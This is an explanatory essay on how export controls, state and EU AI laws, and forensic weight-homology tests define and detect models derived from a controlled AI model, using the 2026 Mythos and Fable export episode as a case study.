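# Which derivatives of a controlled AI model should an agreement restrict?

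## What a definition of descent has to decide

Some laws, licences and proposed treaties restrict who may hold or use a particular AI model, or where it may go. Models are as easy to copy as any other software, and developers routinely build new ones from old ones, so such a rule has to specify which other models it covers. The controlled model is the one that the rule names or describes, and a derivative is any other model that the rule treats as descending from it. If the definition of a derivative is too narrow, the rule won't cover a slightly altered copy, and if it is too broad, the rule will restrict developers who never used the controlled model.

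In June 2026 the United States restricted two AI models without a definition of descent. Anthropic had launched the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, three days before the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any foreign person, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick let a list of trusted partners regain access on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

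The order identified what it restricted by name, and its operative sentence has no term for a modified version, a successor or a model trained on another model's answers. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transfers the order covered: sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. All of these are ways of moving a model, not of making another model from it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June used the phrase "Covered Models", which a statute would normally define, but the letter's relief again applied to a named product, "the Claude Mythos 5 Model".

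Suppose Anthropic had fine-tuned Fable 5, that is, trained it a little further from its existing weights, and sold the result under a new name. A literal reading of Commerce's export controls would have left the new product unrestricted, while a purposive reading would have treated it as Fable 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 posed much the same problem, since Bloomberg described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Commerce handled this by naming both models. The relief of 26 June then covered Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so the two closely related models had different legal statuses for four days.

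Successors are harder to classify. "The Mythos or Fable models" could be read as a family name that includes later versions, but elsewhere the letter specified version 5 of each. Names are also a poor guide to ancestry. If Anthropic had trained a Fable 6 from scratch, the family name would have covered it even though it was not built from Fable 5's weights. The government eventually gained a hold on successors another way. Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and reserved the right to reimpose a licence, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order. Such a commitment binds the company whatever it builds, so nobody has to decide which models descend from which.

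The order did not apply to a foreign laboratory that had collected Fable's answers between 9 and 12 June and trained a model on them. Lutnick had addressed only Anthropic, about Anthropic's own models.

These gaps caused no trouble during the eighteen days the models were offline, largely because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and so controlled every lawful copy. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the first altered copy would have raised the question of whether it counted as a descendant.

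### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Lawyers spent those eighteen days debating the more basic question of whether a foreigner who types a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. That argument depends on how descent is defined.

The Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Bureau can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*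 notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, distinguishes three possible scopes for the control. A control on the weights fits the regulations best, because the weights are the technology itself, but it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, since ordinary users never receive the weights. A control on dangerous outputs is arguable, since an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item. A control on any access to the running model has the weakest legal basis. Mayer Brown observed that Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology (a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce,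 had covered weights). It also observed that the letter did not identify the controlled items for which Mythos and Fable were supposedly necessary.

Commerce's past guidance weighs against the access theory. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a 2014 advisory opinion in which the Bureau found no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would give the Bureau power over remote access, and Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacked that power. The bill's sponsors were thinking more about rented chips than about models. Commerce also focused on chips in November, when it issued an interim rule on remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips and servers, according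 to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, thought the June letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

The government's best available answer relies on distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues on Commerce's behalf that a group of users can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train their own model on the replies, so giving them access is as good as handing the model over. The essay then answers this argument with an analogy to software. Engineers can work back from object code, which machines run, to source code, which people write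 and read. The process is slow and imperfect, but it is possible, and yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a model a release.

The analogy has limits. The exclusion applies to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export, although a user in Toronto who queries Fable receives only text, not a program. More importantly, decompiling object code recovers something close to the original program, while distilling a model produces a different network, with its own weights, that imitates the teacher more or less well. Access is therefore equivalent to release only if the student counts as the teacher in another form, a question that neither the letter nor any court has answered.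 Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, dropped its case once access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### How a model is made, and how another is made from it

The developer of a language model first chooses its architecture, which is the number and size of the network's layers and how they connect. The developer then assembles training data, mostly text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's weights, often hundreds of billions of them, start as random numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 10^11 weights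 on 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Further training on selected examples and human or automated feedback then turns the model from a text predictor into an assistant.

The finished weights and the architecture together are the whole working model. Two developers who use the same architecture and data but start from different random numbers will end up with different weights, and much of the forensic work relies on this.

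A model can be derived from another in several ways, some of which preserve more of the parent than others. Copying reproduces every weight exactly. Quantising stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and changes almost every weight slightly. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on new data, and may run for an hour or for months. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average, *λw*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*w*₂, of two models with the same architecture. If *w*₁ is the controlled model's weights, a definition has to state how large *λ* must be for the merged model to count as its descendant.

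Distillation transfers no weights. The student model can differ from the teacher in architecture and size, and its developer needs only the teacher's answers. Any customer can get these answers from a closed-weight model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, calls distillation a standard method that every AI laboratory uses, including American ones that distil their own models.

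A legal definition could be based on any of the ingredients in this process. A weight-reuse test covers models built from the controlled model's weights. An output test covers models trained on the controlled model's answers. An architecture test covers models with the same network design, and a data test covers models trained on the same material. A capability test covers any model that performs as well as the controlled one on agreed measures, whatever its origin, so it is more a substitute for a test of descent than an example of one.

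The June episode shows why someone might want the substitute. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or model, or whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it. Spencer Fane recounts that Anthropic's testing had reproduced the reported results with less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, even a rule that correctly traced every descendant of Fable would have left the capability commercially available in other models.

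### Items, acts and actors

All five tests define an item to restrict, but a rule can also restrict an act or an actor. War on the Rocks distinguishes distillation, a technique, from extraction, a fraud. A legislature could apply that distinction by prohibiting model extraction (querying a closed-weight model without authorisation in order to train or improve another) without restricting the resulting model, and bills in Congress have taken this approach. The Entity List restricts actors. It is a US government list of foreign persons and organisations, and American suppliers often need a licence to deal with anyone on it, according to a US Department of Justice (2026) court complaint. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of evading detection in a distillation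 attack, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that such attacks could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations.

A government that lists a company doesn't have to prove what the company's model descends from, but the listing does nothing about copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. In practice, regimes mix restrictions on items, acts and actors. Lutnick's letter named an item, forbade certain acts with it, and addressed one actor.

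The choice of legal instrument determines who must comply and who must prove what. Export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal rules on the cross-border movement of goods, services, technology, information and money, bind whoever moves the item. The exporter must work out in advance whether the item needs a licence. The law firm Finnegan describes the standard as strict liability, meaning a company is liable even if it did not know that its conduct could break the rules. That is tolerable where a developer can check the facts, as with weights it downloaded itself, but much harsher where the definition depends on something the developer may be unable to find out, such as whether text scraped from the web includes another model's answers.

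A licence in the other sense, the terms on which a developer lets others use its model, is narrower because it binds mainly those who accept it. A developer who alleges a breach ordinarily has to prove it in court. Treaties bind states, which must then pass laws to bind their own companies. There is usually no court with compulsory powers to enforce a treaty, so a government that suspects a breach has to persuade other governments or an inspectorate, with evidence that the accused state may be reluctant to supply. Any of these instruments can shift the burden of proof with a presumption of descent, which treats a model as a derivative until its developer shows otherwise.

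Physical goods are comparatively easy to trace. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, explains that inspectors follow serial numbers and visit sites to confirm that an item is where the exporter sent it. Model weights have no serial number that survives retraining, and the nearest equivalent is statistical evidence.

### What a provenance test returns

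A provenance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the suspect model arose independently of the controlled one. The examiner measures how similar the two models are. The p-value is how often independent models would score at least as high. One way to estimate it is to compare the controlled model with *n* models known to be unrelated to it. If *k* of them are at least as similar to the controlled model as the suspect is, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 99 unrelated models, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when none of them is as similar as the suspect.

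An examiner declares two models related when the p-value falls below a chosen threshold. That threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of unrelated models that the test wrongly calls related. The test's power is the share of true descendants that it detects. If a regulator screens 10,000 models, 50 of which descend from the controlled one, a test with 90% power and a 1% false positive rate would find 45 of the 50. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,950 unrelated models, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be descendants. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean a 99% chance that the suspect model is a descendant. A false positive rate that a scientific journal would accept can be far too high for a rule that exposes companies to penalties.

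Choosing the null hypothesis takes as much care as choosing the threshold. Independent developers often use similar architectures and train on much the same public text, so their models resemble one another. If the comparison group contains only models with different designs and training data, the examiner may mistake this resemblance for evidence of descent. Even when the examiner correctly rejects independence, the test may not show which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

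What an examiner can establish also depends on access. A white-box examiner can compare the models' weights number by number, while a black-box examiner can only send prompts and study the replies, which may be similar even when the models are different. Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight suspect model, but examining those of a closed-weight one requires the developer's consent or a legal power to compel access. Because the comparison needs both models' weights, the owner of the controlled model may also have to give the examiner access.

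A poorly drawn definition of descent can miss real descendants or catch independent models, and better statistics can't fix either error. Even with perfect accuracy, a test for weight reuse would miss a student model that learned everything from the controlled model's answers, and a test for shared architecture would catch a developer who read a published design and trained a network from randomly initialized weights. Under a presumption of descent, that developer would have to prove that its model didn't descend from the controlled one, probably by showing its training records to its accuser.

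## Weight reuse in legal texts, and how much retraining ends it

The narrowest definition of descent is the weight-reuse test, under which exact copies, quantised copies, fine-tuned versions and merges all count as derivatives.

Researchers who chart families of open-weight models use the same boundary. A December 2025 study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, counted further training, quantisation and merging as links between a parent and its descendants, but not shared architecture or code. Hugging Face's labels are similar. Uploaders can name the base model and mark their upload as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the base model's), a quantised copy or a merge.

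A family tree of AI models can link a model to an ancestor five steps back, however much training lies between them. Legislators have to decide whether a restriction on the ancestor should reach that far, and who is responsible for the resulting model. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels have mostly based these decisions on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their thresholds look similar but have quite different effects.

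One example shows the differences. Company A trains a model with 10^12 weights on 2 × 10^13 tokens and publishes the weights. At six operations per weight per token, the training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Company B downloads the weights, trains them on another 5.8 × 10^12 tokens, and keeps the result private. Its training takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, about 29% of the operations used in the original training.

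### The American control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created export classification 4E091 for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. The Bureau would presume approval for eighteen listed partners, such as Japan and Germany, and presume denial for everyone else. The framework did not restrict customers' access to hosted models, which Commerce's letter to Anthropic cut off seventeen months later.

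The Bureau chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish their architectures, and others can reverse-engineer the supporting code, but neither produces anything useful without the trained weights. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips, which the Bureau was restricting at the same time.

The rule never had any practical effect, because Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce it. But GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, concluded on 12 May 2026 in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce therefore still had a written legal definition of controlled weights when Lutnick restricted Mythos and Fable by name a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on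 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its interim rule on remote access to chips. Some of the 2025 chip provisions survived, but 4E091 did not, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States now has no export classification for model weights, and anyone who drafts a new one will face the problems that the Bureau tried to solve in 2025.

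The Bureau dealt with descendants mainly by adding up training operations. It defined "operations" to include a model's first training and any later training, and gave fine-tuning as an example. The total includes training done by anyone, so further training can only raise it. A fine-tuned copy of a controlled closed-weight model would have had the parent's 10^26 operations plus its own, so no amount of retraining would have ended the control.

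4E091 also added together the training operations of successive owners. Suppose a laboratory had trained a closed-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a customer had licensed the weights and trained them with another 1.5 × 10^25. The customer's version would have needed an export licence even though its parent did not. In this respect, 4E091 was based on the whole training history of a set of weights, including any parent's training, more than on descent from a controlled model.

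Quantising a model involves no training, so it leaves the total unchanged. The classification does not mention quantised copies, but a note to a separate provision on foreign-made models does. Under that note, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, a controlled foreign-made model includes versions that someone has fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise modified after training. An American exporter might have argued that rounded numbers are no longer values "learned during training", the phrase that defined the controlled weights. The argument is weak, since it would have freed any model from control once its owner rounded the weights, but the drafters could have ruled it out by putting the note in the classification.

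The provision on foreign-made models is a "foreign direct product" rule, a type of rule by which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated advanced chips and servers as major components of a plant, and model weights as the plant's product. If a Korean company had trained a closed-weight model from scratch in Seoul, using more than 10^26 operations on chips subject to American controls, the weights would have come under American jurisdiction because of the chips, even though the model was not derived from an American one.

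Weight reuse still mattered for later versions. The Bureau explained that a foreign-made model already subject to the rule would remain so after further training on other chips. If the Korean company had fine-tuned its model on Korean chips outside the American list, the new version would still have been subject to American rules because of the chips used to train the original.

### The exemption for models built from published weights

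The control did not cover open-weight models. The Bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It cited small companies that had built leading translation tools on open-weight models. Such companies download weights to adapt them, so exempting only the original files would have helped them little. The Bureau therefore extended the exemption to models derived from published weights, up to a limit on further training.

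A derived model lost the exemption if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a base figure, whichever was higher. The Bureau's explanation, printed before the regulation, gives 2 × 10^25, but the classification's figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is binding. The 10% that appears in some summaries comes from a different provision, on training data generated by another model.

The regulation does not make clear what the 25% applies to. It refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", but the classification has two notes with that number. One is a technical note that defines operations as first training plus all later training. The other concerns the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model. Secondary accounts disagree about the base figure.

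If the 25% applied to the parent's training, Company B could have added up to 3.0 × 10^25 operations. It added 3.5 × 10^25, so it would have lost the exemption. If the 25% applied to the total of 1.55 × 10^26, Company B's share would have been 23% and it would have kept the exemption. A limit of a quarter of the total is the same as a limit of a third of the parent's training, or 4.0 × 10^25 operations here, because *A*/(*P* + *A*) ≤ 1/4 is equivalent to *A* ≤ *P*/3, where *P* is the parent's training and *A* is the additional training. If the 25% applied to the compute needed to match the best published model, the result would have depended on what other developers had released.

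The technical note supports the total, because it defines "operations". But another part of the rule, as AGORA reproduces it, let approved foreign data centres fine-tune a controlled model as long as this took no more than 25% of the training operations of the "original" model. An exporter could have argued that the drafters wrote "original" when they meant the parent, and so meant something else where they left the word out. The government could have answered that they meant the same 25% throughout. The total seems to me the more literal reading, but nobody ever had to litigate the question.

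Even without the exemption, Company B's model might not have needed a licence. The Bureau also excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable published model. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, Company B's model, trained with 1.55 × 10^26, would have been excluded regardless of which model it was derived from. The regulations also did not control published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send its private model to one foreign customer but not to release the same model to everyone.

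### Rules that look for a responsible developer

The other rules use retraining thresholds mainly to decide who has safety duties. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies of such a model, copies combined with other software, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that these derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of causing critical harm.

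If the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result would have become a covered model in its own right, and the company that fine-tuned it would have become its developer. Company B meets both conditions, so it would have taken on a developer's duties for the new model. A common AI chip, the Nvidia H100, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% utilisation, so Company B's 3.5 × 10^25 operations would take about 24 million chip-hours, or nearly $50 million at $2 an hour. If Company B had stopped at 2.9 × 10^25 operations, Company A would have remained responsible for a modification that it had not made and might not have known about.

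The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose AI models use a fraction instead. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties under the EU's AI Act, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Company B stays below its limit of 4.0 × 10^25 operations, so it does not become a provider. The Commission calls the one-third threshold an indicative criterion, so regulators have some room to decide otherwise.

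The gap between a fixed threshold and a fractional one widens as parent models grow. For a parent trained with 1.2 × 10^27 operations, SB 1047 would have treated a company as a new developer once it added 3 × 10^25, only 2.5% of the original training. Under the European fraction, a company could add nearly 4 × 10^26 operations without becoming a provider. The AI Act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, about a fortieth of what that company could add.

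California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no separate threshold for retraining. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Company B's model took 1.55 × 10^26 operations in total. However, whether a person is a frontier developer under SB 53 also depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use. Company B used only 3.5 × 10^25 operations itself, so it probably doesn't have a frontier developer's duties, even though its model appears to be a frontier model.

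The closest federal counterpart is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of 2 June 2026 by two members of the House (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It has the same 10^26 threshold and also counts later modifications, but it drops the condition about the developer's own compute. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. If Company A's training counts towards the total, Company B is a frontier developer as long as it meets the revenue test.

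The draft leaves it unclear whether Company A's training counts. Obernolte and Trahan define an AI model as a set of weights, so any fine-tuning, however brief, produces a different model. They count both the original training run "of such model" and the modifications that "the developer of such model" applies to it. If Company B's model is new and has a new developer, its original training run could be Company A's run or only Company B's.

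Neither answer works well. If the parent's run counts, a bank that spends an afternoon adapting Company A's model to its own documents becomes a frontier developer, because the total was already above 10^26. If the parent's run does not count, a company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to Company A's model, bringing the total to 2.1 × 10^26, and stay outside the law. A minimum share for the new training would exempt the bank, but the draft has none.

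| Rule | What it measures | Limit in the example | Company B, with 3.5 × 10^25 operations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4E091, 25% of the parent | Additional training | 3.0 × 10^25 | Loses the exemption for published weights |
| 4E091, 25% of the total | Additional training | 4.0 × 10^25 | Keeps the exemption |
| SB 1047 | Additional training and its cost | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Becomes the developer of a new covered model |
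| EU guidelines | Additional training as a share of the original | 4.0 × 10^25 | Does not become a provider |
| SB 53 | Total training, plus the developer's own compute | 10^26 | Has a frontier-scale model but is probably not a frontier developer |
| Great American AI Act draft | Total training | 10^26 | Is a frontier developer if Company A's run counts and its revenue exceeds $50 million |

Under SB 1047 and the EU guidelines, a company that retrains a model past a set threshold becomes a new responsible developer, on the reasonable view that it then knows more about the result than the original developer does. Crossing the threshold in 4E091 instead removed an exemption, because a heavily retrained model might be much stronger than the weights anyone could download.

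An agreement that restricts a named model should therefore be careful about borrowing a threshold from a law that assigns responsibility. If the agreement treated a model as new once a company had added a third of the original compute, the company could remove the restriction by training the model further, which usually makes it more capable. SB 1047 avoided this because the new model was also covered. The agreement could likewise make the retraining company responsible and keep its model restricted.

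There is still a case for ending descent after enough retraining. If a company starts from a controlled model and trains it with a hundred times the parent's compute, the parent accounts for about 1% of the total, and the company could have started from random weights with little extra compute. Restricting its model forever because of that 1% would do little for security. A company that knew the rule in advance could easily avoid the problem, but one that learned of its model's ancestry only after training could lose its whole investment.

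### What a compute threshold leaves out

Suppose that instead of Company B, five companies work on Company A's model, each adding 10^25 operations to the previous company's version. Together they add 5 × 10^25, more than any of the retraining limits in the example. But no single company reaches SB 1047's fixed limit or a third of the original compute, so if each is judged separately, none becomes responsible for the final model. SB 1047 would have treated all five versions as derivatives of Company A's model and left Company A responsible for them.

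4E091 attached the count to the model rather than the company, which suits a chain like this better. However, publication could restart the count. If each of the first four companies had published its version, the fifth could have named the fourth's weights as its published parent and counted only its own 10^25 operations. A drafter could prevent this by counting from the earliest ancestor, but that would require a training record for every model in the chain, and small developers may not keep such records.

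Merges are awkward because they can have two parents and need almost no training. Suppose a developer averages two closed-weight models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Neither parent was subject to 4E091. The merged model crosses the threshold if their training is added together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but not if only the larger parent counts. Adding is also misleading when both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base, since it counts the base's training twice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's principle that no operation should count more than once would have helped here, but the bureau placed it in the provision on training data generated by other models.

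The exemption for published weights is worse suited to merges. It covered a model "derived from a model whose parameters have been published". A merge of a published model and a controlled closed-weight model fits that description and involves no additional training that could exceed the limit, so the exemption, read literally, would have covered it even if most of its weights came from the controlled parent. The Bureau surely did not intend this, and requiring all of a model's parents to be published would have prevented it. The EU's one-third test has a similar difficulty when neither parent is the main one, because the size of the limit depends on which parent is the original.

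Pruning raises the opposite problem. It removes weights that contribute little, usually to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, and developers often retrain the model briefly afterward. Under 4E091, a pruned model's operation count included all of its parent's training, so a controlled model cut to a tenth of its size would still have been controlled, even if it could no longer do the things that worried the government. At the extreme, a developer might copy a single layer from the parent and train everything around it from random weights. The new model would still start partly from the parent's weights, and a count of operations sets no minimum share of copied weights below which the reuse stops mattering.

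All the thresholds also depend on figures that the developer holds. Anyone who downloads a model can count its weights, but not the tokens it was trained on. With Company A's architecture, 3.0 × 10^25 operations correspond to 5.0 × 10^12 tokens, so whether Company B passes a threshold at that level depends on training logs that only Company B has. Reinforcement learning makes the accounting harder because much of its compute is used to have the model produce practice answers. One company might count this as training and another as data collection, which 4E091 left out of the total.

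The parent model's training compute may be secret too. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a company cannot learn or estimate the original compute of a model that poses systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Company B's retraining used more than ten times that, so it makes Company B a provider if Company A has kept its training compute secret, but not if Company A has disclosed it. Forensic tests are of limited help with these figures, because even good evidence that Company B started from Company A's weights would not show exactly how many operations it added.

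## What forensic tests of weight reuse can establish

A model built from someone else's weights usually carries evidence of where it started, even if the developer keeps its training logs private. The evidence comes from the random values that the weights have when training begins. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit uses its own set of weights to compute one number from the layer's input. The order of the units is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. During training the units take on different roles, and which unit takes which role depends largely on the initial random values.

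If two developers train the same architecture on the same text from different random weights, many units in one model may do much the same job as units in the other, but in different positions. Fine-tuning leaves each unit where it was, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 500 in the parent, usually even after long retraining. An examiner with access to a model's internals can look for this correspondence directly, while one who can only query it has to look for traces of the parent in its replies.

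### Exact tests on the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this correspondence into a test with exact p-values. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

The examiner shuffles the controlled model's hidden units, moving each unit's connections with it, so the shuffled model behaves exactly like the original. Suppose the developer drew the starting weights without regard to the units' order, and the training method treats every unit alike. Training was then just as likely to produce the shuffled model as the original. The examiner measures how similar the suspect model is to the original and to, say, 99 shuffled versions. If the suspect had an independent start, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the similarity ranking, so it has exactly a 1% chance of coming first.

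This removes the difficulty of choosing a comparison group. The shuffled versions have the controlled model's architecture, training data and abilities, so none of these can explain a match. The test doesn't detect distillation, however. A student learns from the teacher's answers, which are identical for every shuffled version, so it can't learn the order of the teacher's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a student trained from its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher.

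Reaching a very small p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the pairing follows the original order. For a layer with *h* units, it uses Spearman's rank correlation,

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between unit *i*'s position and its partner's. A perfect match gives *r* = 1. Unrelated models give values scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√*h*, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations from chance. The examiner then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

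The assumptions about random starts and training methods need to hold for only one of the two models. A regulator could therefore rely on the controlled model's developer to vouch for its own training, and the suspect's developer couldn't blame a match on its own unusual methods. Most common training methods qualify, but one that set a different learning rate for each unit according to its position would not. Deliberate changes to the suspect can hide a real relationship but can't make false matches more common, so a low p-value is much stronger evidence of reuse than a high one is of independence.

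Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the architecture of Llama-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. According to the models' documented histories, 69 of the 210 pairs belonged to the same family, and the tests identified all 69. Many of the p-values were below 2.2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles at full precision. One of the descendants was Llemma, a mathematics model that had received 750 billion tokens of training on top of Llama 2. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's training, more than the one-third at which the European guidelines would make the retraining company a provider. The tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was related to the largest version of Llama 2.

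Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's did, even though CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2 and Amber was trained from scratch.

The exact test needs two models with the same architecture. When the architectures differ, Zhu and colleagues rely on a feature of many language models, in which each hidden unit multiplies two signals. The examiner matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once using each signal. The two matchings should agree if the models are related, even if the units are in a different order or one model has more of them, and should be independent if the models are unrelated.

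Zhu and colleagues have no proof that this version gives exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. They also trained two copies of OLMo, a fully open model, on the same data, starting from different random weights. At four points in training, the test gave 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last figure would count as a match at a 5% threshold, but it was the lowest of 16 results from four tests on these two models, and chance alone would often produce one that low.

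This version can also locate copied parts. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers the smaller model's layers came from.

### How far to trust a tiny p-value

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a second white-box test. It starts from a model's embedding table, which holds *n* numbers for every token. The examiner finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. This rotation should be random for independent models, but for related ones it should leave the *n* coordinates roughly in place or at most reorder them. A score *c*, which is at most *n*, measures how close the rotation comes to doing this. The p-value is approximately *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2), where the factor *n*! allows for every possible reordering.

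In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained a new table with a different way of splitting text into tokens. They kept the other weights as a starting point. With *n* = 896, the formula gives a p-value below 1 only when the score exceeds about 102. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the score was 94.5, so the test found no evidence of reuse. After 12 billion tokens, the score was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10^-20,806.

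Such a number is not literally the chance of error, because calculating it assumes that the examiner has the right files, that the models' histories are as described and that an approximate formula stays accurate at extreme values. A mislabelled file is far more likely than one chance in 10^20,806, and a widely used set of models discussed below contains one.

Another experiment shows how the test could implicate an innocent developer. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights) and two datasets. Models matched if they shared a seed, but not if they shared only a dataset. So if two developers run the same public training program with its default seed, their models could start from identical weights and later appear related, although neither developer used anything the other had trained. A definition of weight reuse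 should therefore refer to trained weights, and an examiner who finds a match should rule out a shared seed.

The owner of a closed-weight controlled model might not have to disclose all its weights. Zhang and Goldstein's test compares one pair of matrices at a time, so the owner could give an examiner the embedding table and keep the rest private.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

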